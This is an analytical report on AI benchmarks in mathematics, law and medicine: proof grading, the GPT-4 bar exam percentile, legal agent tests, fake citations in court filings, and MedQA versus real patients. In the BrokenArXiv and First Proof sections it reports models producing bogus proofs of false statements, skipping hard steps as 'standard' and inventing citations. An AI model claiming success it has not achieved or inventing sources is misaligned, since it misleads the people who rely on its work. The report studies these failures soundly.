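| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4 on its own was nearly as accurate as the jury, while Gemini gave Claude's solutions 19 points too many. The agreement between the jury and the human reviewers is a little less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers could read the jury's explanations. They also assumed that the jury had found every mistake in the two geometry problems, where many solutions contained pages of algebra. Still, a grader like o3-mini, which overrated solutions twentyfold, would not have produced this table.

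The gap between answers and proofs had not closed for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on AIME 2026 but got less than half the points on the USAMO, a milder version of the 2025 problem. With six problems and four attempts at each, the 95% margin on its score is about ±20 points, even if the attempts are independent. That is too wide to rank models precisely, but it can't explain the best model's rise from 25% to 95%. The 2026 problems may have been somewhat easier or harder than those of 2025, though hardly enough to matter.

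Results from the summer are consistent with this. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a blog post by the software company Cline, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 42 on the 2026 IMO, where gold required 29. Models did the grading, without a human check like MathArena's.

### Proving things that are false

Contest problems never require proving a false statement, so contest scores don't show whether a model would notice one. MathArena tests this with BrokenArXiv, a benchmark based on recent research papers. A language model rewrites a result from a paper's abstract into a statement that contradicts it. If the paper disproved a conjecture, for example, the false statement might be the conjecture itself. People check the statements, and the tested model is then told, "Try to prove the following statement". It earns full credit for objecting or admitting failure, half credit for proving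 something different without saying so, and none for "proving" the statement as given.

As of May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 72%, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A model could therefore write nearly perfect olympiad proofs and still produce bogus ones most of the time when the request was impossible.

Obedience explains part of this. In a follow-up on 56 statements, the researchers asked models to say whether each one was true or false. Gemini had scored 14% when told to prove the false versions, but it now identified 61% of them as false. It also accepted 81% of the original, true statements. If half of the statements a mathematician brings to it are false, then the share of false ones among those it accepts is

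0.39 / (0.39 + 0.81) = 0.33

so a third of its approvals would be wrong. Letting Gemini criticise and revise its proofs raised its original score only to 35%, because it mostly tried to repair the proof instead of doubting the statement.

Models thus kept claiming success after their olympiad scores had improved. GPT-5.5's result suggests that at least one model was doing this less by the spring of 2026.

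### Research questions with unpublished answers

Olympiad problems have short solutions that use school mathematics, and many resemble earlier problems. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, instead tests models on questions from its contributors' own research. The contributors have found proofs but not published them.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten such questions, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. They had dropped one candidate question because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

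Of 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten questions had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best, passing on six questions. It is a harness, a program that calls existing models many times, here mainly GPT-5.5 Pro, to propose, check and revise solutions. ProofCouncil lost its attempt at another question to a technical fault at OpenAI. GPT-5.5 Pro solved that question on its own, so a fair guess is that ProofCouncil could have solved seven. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own passed on five questions and cost $117 in total, compared with $3,186 for ProofCouncil.

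The solutions varied a great deal in how much they owed to published work:

- **Paper Möbius bands.** The question was a variant of one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had spent about four years on and solved in a published paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them did not cite the paper, although they used its labels for points and lines. The referees considered this close to plagiarism. It still took some skill, because his theorem did not apply directly.
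- **A random heat equation.** ProofCouncil proved the result by a different route from the human authors, who had needed four to five weeks, and established something slightly stronger along the way. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless.
- **Maps between four-dimensional boxes.** No system got far. GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the question's author that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem.

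The referees also noted that when systems failed, they tended to write out the routine parts in great detail and skip the hardest step, often citing "standard arguments". o3-mini had done much the same a year earlier, calling the steps it skipped "trivial". Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading such work is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

For the next round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks for wrong solutions. If a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, then a system that is right with probability p should submit only if

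p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > ½

ProofCouncil, now using mainly GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten new questions, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for only $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a set of instructions from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five questions and got three of the other five right. In 2025, models almost never declined. The paper also reports that a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of the ten.

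*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because the questions and the scoring changed. For the same reason, the rise from five to seven is weak evidence by itself that OpenAI's models improved. Seven of ten is a strong result in either round, since no model could have read the answers.

### Problems that nobody had solved

First Proof questions have known answers, though these may be unpublished, while open problems have none. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. In August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In November, according to *Notes on Generative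 AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with Claude. The proof is a Lean file of about 17 million lines.

Famous successes don't show how often systems succeed, because people announce successes and keep quiet about failures, as the mathematician Terence Tao has warned. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) repeat his warning in *FrontierMath Erdős* and test systems on a list of problems fixed in advance. The list has 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, chosen for interest and difficulty, and a system must settle each one in Lean for at most $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two problems (3%), and the other four systems settled none.

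The number of problems attempted is also known for OpenAI's October 2026 release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for a number or shape that disproves a conjecture.

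A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, so its score on these problems reflects only its ability on new questions.

This holds only if the problems are really open. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that listed them as open, explained that GPT-5 had instead done a useful literature search, finding existing solutions in papers he didn't know about. A formal proof doesn't rule out this mistake, because Lean checks the steps, not whether someone has already published them. Lean also doesn't check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant.

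A model can also recall methods. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 groups of results from OpenAI's release and found new constructions, established theorems applied in new settings, and adaptations of earlier work that needed clearer credit. Human mathematicians work in all three ways, and adapting a method to a problem it has never solved is close to what this report means by transferable skill. The stronger claim, that models only reproduce solutions they have seen, no longer holds for mathematics. Low success rates limit how often a user can rely on this skill, and none of these tests cover other parts of research, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

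### How quickly the 2025 finding aged

Petrov and colleagues were right about the models they tested. Their graders were competent, the problems were new, and later work on MathArena gives no reason to doubt the low marks. The researchers also suggested that the training methods of the time might not be enough for rigorous proofs and that closing the gap would take "substantial advances". Either those advances came within months or closing the gap required less than they thought. A prediction for the 2026 contest based on the 25% figure would have been 70 percentage points too low.

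A similar thing may have happened with formal proofs. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 could prove only 17% of a set of recent research results in Lean, and concluded that models could not yet do this for most research mathematics on a reasonable budget. In October, OpenAI published more than 150 results with complete Lean proofs. The two figures come from different problems and budgets, so they don't measure the rate of progress, but the May figure would have been a poor basis for predicting the October results.

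The list of mistakes from 2025 is still more relevant to current models than the scores are. Gemini invented theorems in 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro invented a citation in June 2026. In October, the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A mathematician reading a model's proof today should still start by checking the references and any step described as standard.

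## The bar exam and the work of a lawyer

Many American states use the two-day Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from writing. The written half consists of six short essays, answered from memory, and two performance tests, in which candidates get all the documents and legal sources they need and write something like a memo. The most common passing score is 270.

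In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* said that GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam, around the 90th percentile, and that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the exam, reported a score of about 297 in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) and saw potential for such models to support legal services. News reports mostly repeated the percentile, though OpenAI had not explained how it was calculated.

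### One score and four percentiles

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. A runner who finishes ten kilometres in 50 minutes might beat 70% of the field in a charity race and 10% in a club championship.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which group GPT-4 had beaten. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, but Illinois used to publish them for its very similar exam. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentions using a chart of this kind, so the Illinois chart is probably the source of GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure.

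GPT-4's bar exam score looks better when it is compared with the scores of February candidates. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart and about 282 on a July chart. Against July candidates, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

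About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeaters, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time. Their average is about 287.6. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4

(298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30

standard deviations above the average, or at the 62nd percentile.

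Some of those people failed and did not become lawyers. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, and removing them leaves

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 0.45

so GPT-4 beat about 45% of the people who passed. (Martínez's abstract says 48%, which is his table's figure for a score of 300.) The table gives percentiles for several scores:

| Score | February candidates | July candidates | First-timers | Those who passed |
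|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 98 | 90 | 82 | 74 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 280 | 73 | 48 | 41 | 15 |
| 270 | 58 | 37 | 31 | 0 |

Someone who barely passes outscores more than half of the February candidates but none of the people who passed. Each column is a fair answer to a different question, but a reader who hears "90th percentile on the bar exam" probably doesn't imagine a comparison group full of people retaking it. The last column is the closest to a comparison with lawyers, but it is still rough, because candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the passing mark and have little reason to try.

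The same correction lowers GPT-3.5 to about the 2nd percentile among first-time test takers. GPT-4, at the 62nd, was still a very large improvement.

### The written half

GPT-4 scored 158 of its 298 points on multiple choice and 140 on writing. Those scores are at about the 79th and 42nd percentiles among first-time test takers, and at the 69th and 15th among people who passed. The last figure is calculated as if nobody passed with fewer than 135 points for writing. Some people do, by making up for it on multiple choice, so the true figure is probably a few points higher. GPT-4 still did worst on writing, which Martínez considers the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work.

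He could reproduce the multiple-choice result. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original study. It got 70.9% when the prompt only told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Those results correspond to about 150 and 164 points, or the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test takers, so the score depends partly on how the prompt is written.

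The essay score is harder to trust. Official graders work from detailed guidelines and first practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues marked GPT-4's essays themselves by comparing them with good sample answers from Maryland, whose original marks are unknown. They are lawyers but did not report any training as bar graders, and at first they knew whose essays they were marking. They later sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave marks as high or higher, though apparently also without official guidelines. Martínez also found the jump in the writing score suspicious because GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the essay section of the GRE.

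If the true writing score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-timers on the written half of the exam. It would fail in most states only if the score were more than 28 points lower. So it is fairly safe to say that GPT-4 passed, but it beat 90% of candidates only when compared with people who take the exam in February.

### Licensing a person and trusting a model

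Narayanan and Kapoor's objection in AI Snake Oil would apply even if the 90th-percentile ranking were correct, because lawyers don't answer bar questions for a living. A client might ask about the consequences of a new technology or of last week's ruling, and a model would have few similar examples to draw on. Lawyers can also look things up at work, so a comparison with candidates who had internet access would be more informative than the closed-book exam. They thought it would be best to study professionals using the tools in their jobs.

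Their other worry, leaked questions, is weaker here. They themselves noted that OpenAI's collaborators seemed to have used a new exam. It was the July 2022 bar exam, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical article on language models in legal practice, grants that the bar exam, unlike artificial benchmarks, is designed to measure people's ability to solve legal problems. States rely on the exam to decide who can practise law, but not on the exam alone. Nearly all candidates have spent three years at law school, and the exam screens out those who learned too little there. It can therefore leave out abilities that law graduates can be expected to have, such as noticing that a document is missing from the file, even though GPT-4 can't be assumed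 to have them.

A better reply is that the score was a good sign of what was coming. GPT-3.5 failed the exam badly and GPT-4 passed it, and lawyers then began to use such models in large numbers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Many summer associates hope for a job offer, so they would have little reason to keep using a tool that made their work worse, though popularity doesn't prove quality.

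### Whole pieces of legal work

The best models now answer most short legal questions correctly. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 88.3% in October 2026, just behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 88.6%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*.

In May 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests models on complete assignments. The model receives an instruction and a client's file and has to produce a document for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). In one public task, the model gets the contracts of a company that is up for sale and has to report on every clause that a change of owner would trigger. A model gets credit only if its work meets every criterion on an expert's list.

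The best model in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of the tasks. By 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) with 27.1%. Between the two results, Harvey and Vals AI repaired some tasks and improved the software that runs the models, so better models may not account for the whole rise. With 120 tasks, the margin of error is also about eight points either way.

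Gemini met 96.3% of the individual criteria. That sounds like a different test, but small gaps add up. If a task has 35 criteria and the model's misses are independent, the chance of meeting them all is

0.963³⁵ = 0.27

or 27%. Which of the two figures matters depends on who reads the document next. A senior lawyer who adds one missing clause to an otherwise sound report has saved most of a day. A client who relies on the same report without a lawyer may not find out about the clause until the sale has gone through. Neither figure says how far models are behind lawyers, because the leaderboard has no human score, and a good junior lawyer would probably miss an item fairly often too.

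Doing well on short questions did not guarantee doing well on whole assignments. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 held the top two places on LegalBench, but their successor, Fable 5.2, completed only 5% of the tasks in Vals AI's run.

Grading against a list of criteria can also miss errors in a document. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore gives no credit for a task if the document contains a material hallucination, an invented statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any model in the top 15, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met slightly fewer criteria but averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task and came first with 20.8%.

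Members of the public need different things from a model than law firms do, including referrals to local help, which the bar exam doesn't test. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a test of 23 models as a first stop for people with civil legal problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at pointing people to local help, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria.

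### Briefs that cite invented cases

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI's announcement, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, whose brief cited several court cases that ChatGPT had made up. A legal citation has a fixed form, with two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page, a court and a year. A model can fill in each part plausibly even when no such case exists, and the result looks like good legal research.

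Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it misses whatever judges didn't notice. Not every listed case led to a penalty.

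The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimated, when the database was smaller, that there was one documented instance for every 41,000 American cases filed since 2023.

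Most of the people responsible are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Nearly all of those lawyers must have passed a bar exam. The exam would not have tested whether they could find a case and check that it exists, because candidates write the essays from memory and the performance tests supply the sources. The profession relies instead on training and the threat of penalties. Courts hold whoever signs a brief responsible for it, whatever tool produced it, and several have been harsher on lawyers who were evasive afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably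 have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

The database is thus a poor measure of the models themselves, since the count also depends on how many people use them, how many check the output and how many judges notice. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* measured the models directly. The researchers gave several models about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, had invented 6.57% of its citations. If the inventions are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one is

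1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ = 0.74

so a lawyer who filed such briefs unread would be citing imaginary cases about three times out of four. Newer models may do better. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely invented anything in the Artificial Analysis test, but there it had the client's documents in front of it, which is easier than recalling cases.

Tools that search a legal database before they answer also make mistakes. A 2025 study found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though the study tested versions that are now old. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw.

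As invented cases become rarer, errors that are harder to spot may matter more. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware decision from 13 November about a brief that cited real cases but attributed fake quotations to them. When the lawyer learned of this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. Software that checks whether cited cases exist would not have flagged either version.

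## Medical exams, diagnosis and advice to patients

American doctors also have to pass a licensing exam, and researchers began testing language models on its questions early. The best-known collection, MedQA, has a test set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Here is a short one in the same style:

*A 58-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is much higher in his right arm than in his left. What is the most likely diagnosis?*

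*(A) heart attack (B) aortic dissection (C) pulmonary embolism (D) pericarditis*

The answer is B, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A candidate who gets this right knows what the findings mean, but in an emergency room someone first has to think of measuring the blood pressure in both arms.

### How MedQA became the usual evidence

Scores on MedQA rose quickly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, list 50.3% for the best specially trained model of 2022, 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 94.7% for the two best models they tested in September 2026. The passing mark is about 60%, and they put expert level at 87%.

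*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. About 60% used public benchmarks built from exams, most often MedQA, and 40% used hospital data. Researchers probably chose exams largely for convenience, since hospitals have to protect patient records.

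Examiners have spent decades refining the medical licensing exam based on how people do on it, and researchers have studied whether doctors' scores correlate with success later in their careers. Alaa and colleagues argue that nobody had done the same for language models. They want to keep benchmarks but have hospitals check each one against their own records and publish only the result, so that no patient data leaves the hospital.

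They tried this with MedQA at a large academic medical centre. For each question, they took the correct answer, which was a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten patients whose doctors had written that drug or diagnosis in their plan. The models then had to make the corresponding decision from the patient's notes. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last follows from them, because overall accuracy is an average of accuracy after right and after wrong exam answers. For Llama 3,

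0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 + 0.46 × β, so β = 0.39

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases, if the MedQA answer was right | Hospital cases, if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |

Alaa and colleagues compared the third column with the second, saw little improvement, and concluded that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict success with similar patients. Comparing the third column with the fourth is more informative. It shows that a right answer was associated with much more success on similar patients for PMY MedLlama, somewhat more for Llama 3 and almost no more for GPT-4.

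The exam was much worse at ranking the models. Across all seven, MedQA scores and hospital scores correlate at about −0.06. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which lowered its score, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to 0.18. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and all of them are old. The matching was also rough, since two patients with the same drug in their plan may have little else in common. Still, the study is good evidence that a lead of a few points on MedQA was a poor reason to prefer one of these models for hospital work.

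Real notes were difficult partly because they contain far more medical concepts than an exam question, which includes little beyond what the candidate needs. MedQA also has proportionally more questions about diagnosis than hospital work does, and fewer about treatment.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Two other studies used exam questions to test whether the scores reflect real ability. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". In the example above, the options would be heart attack, none of the other answers, pulmonary embolism and pericarditis. Someone who recognises the torn artery will notice that it is missing and choose "none of the other answers", but a model that links chest pain with heart attacks may choose heart attack.

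After a clinician had checked the altered questions, 68 remained. All six models did worse on them, with losses ranging from about 9 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3. The larger losses are far too big to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1's could be, since it amounts to six questions. "None" is a hard option to choose because the candidate has to be sure that all three alternatives are wrong, and examiners rarely make it the right answer, so some doctors would probably lose points too. The results suggest that several models relied on recognising a familiar answer, but they don't show how much of each loss came from the unusual option.

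Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar sets, with and without the answer options. Another model judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Removing the options lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. On MedQA alone, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94.7% to 76.5%, and MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, fell from 92.0% to 56.1%. The gap between these two models grew from less than three points to about 20.

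The average drop of 31 points probably overstates how much the models depended on the options. Chandak and colleagues had discarded questions that make no sense without their options, but this study kept all such questions, including one that asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Some models also seem to have produced less reasoning in the open version. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without, a difference that the shorter prompt can hardly explain. The awkward questions are less likely to explain the contrast between GPT-5.6 Luna and MedGemma, since both models faced them.

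### Questions a model can rebuild from the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of contamination by showing each model only the four options and asking it to write the question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, wrote a question that tested the same thing as the original 26.8% of the time, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did so 9.3% of the time.

Models were also better at answering the questions they could reconstruct:

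| | Could reconstruct | Could not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Without the options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

This looks like memorisation, and the doubling of the gap makes it look worse, because a model that has to produce the answer itself should benefit more from remembering it. But with the options, most models were already close to full marks, which leaves little room for a gap. Odds allow for this. With the options, the odds of a right answer on reconstructable questions, relative to the others, were

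(0.884 / 0.116) / (0.810 / 0.190) = 1.8

and without the options they were

(0.629 / 0.371) / (0.484 / 0.516) = 1.8

so on this scale the advantage did not grow at all.

The remaining advantage may have nothing to do with memory either, because reconstructable questions may be easier. If the options are vitamins A, B12, C and D, a model could guess that the question is about scurvy, and such a question is also easy to answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge this problem and address it in several ways.

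The most direct check is to compare different models on the same question. If reconstructing a question means having memorised it, models that can reconstruct the scurvy question should answer it correctly more often than models that can't. In this comparison, the advantage shrank to an odds ratio of 1.07, which is indistinguishable from none. So the link between reconstructing questions and answering them correctly exists because some questions are easy to do both with. However, this check could miss memorisation of a question that appears on hundreds of websites, because every model may have learned it.

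Two further checks bear on that possibility. In the first, two AI raters read 120 successful reconstructions and found no distinctive detail of the original in any of them, and both judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. This is fairly weak evidence, because the models were told not to invent details about patients. In the second, models received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to finish the text. Naming the source dataset made no difference on average, and the models came close to the original wording in only 10 of 2,160 attempts.

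Even if memory explained the whole gap, it would not explain much of the score. For Qwen 3.7 Plus, the gap with the options was 6.0 points on 26.8% of the questions, which adds

0.268 × 6.0 = 1.6 points

to an average of about 90%. A model may have seen a question without being able to reconstruct it, so this is not a strict upper limit. But together with the other checks, it makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation for most of the rise in scores on medical exams. The options themselves matter far more.

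### What happened when the public asked for advice

None of these tests includes a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

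The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
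|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots were no better at choosing what to do than the control group, who had no chatbots. They were worse at naming relevant conditions, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

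The first three rows show that information was lost at two points. First, participants often left out facts the model needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person added more later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Second, when a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants put one in their answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

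The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors learn to ask. A model that relies on users for a complete description lacks part of a doctor's skill, even if it has as much medical knowledge, so the users are not solely to blame. The table also shows that when the models were given the whole scenario, with no users involved, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time but chose the right action only 56% of the time. At least in these models, identifying a possible illness and judging its urgency are different abilities.

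To check whether MedQA could have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues compared the participants' performance with the models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The two were largely unrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't predict their performance much better. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Across scenarios, their success at choosing the action was only weakly related to that of real people, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated.

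The chats took place between August and October 2024, and newer models are probably better at asking questions. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. Exam scores and simulated patients failed to predict how well people would do, and that finding is more likely to hold up, though it needs repeating with a model that is good at interviewing.

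### Asking questions and ordering tests

Microsoft has built a test, SDBench, that does require a model to ask questions. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into games. The player first sees a two- or three-sentence description of a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils. The player can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the game.

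A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test that isn't in the file, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would be a hint. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The game also adds up the cost of the tests, so that players can't order everything for free.

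Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has a single language model act as a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best separate them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel first asked about hand sanitizer and got the diagnosis right for $795.

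A later version of this study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Physicians without reference materials got 22% of the journal cases right, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

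The models couldn't have got these results by picking out a familiar option or relying on a tidy summary of the case, so two of the main objections to MedQA don't apply. The results are also good evidence that models can diagnose without someone else gathering the facts first. The models may have memorised cases, since the journal published them between 2017 and 2025. In the 2025 version, the researchers set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which the models of the time could not have seen, and accuracy on those was no worse. The newer models tested for the 2026 results could have seen all the cases, although the journal has a paywall. The emergency cases come from a different source, and the lead there was still 33 points.

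The panel seems to matter less than the model playing it. In the 2025 version, o3 got 78.6% right with a simple prompt and 81.9% as a panel, though the panel spent about 40% less on tests. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, likewise reports that much of the improvement in the *Science* study came from stronger models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

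The comparison is less fair to the doctors than the figures suggest. Generalists would normally refer patients like those in the journal cases to a specialist, but no specialists or hospital teams took part. The physicians in the 2025 version also spent only about 12 minutes on each case. The gap on emergency cases is more meaningful than the larger gap on journal cases, because generalists do treat emergency patients.

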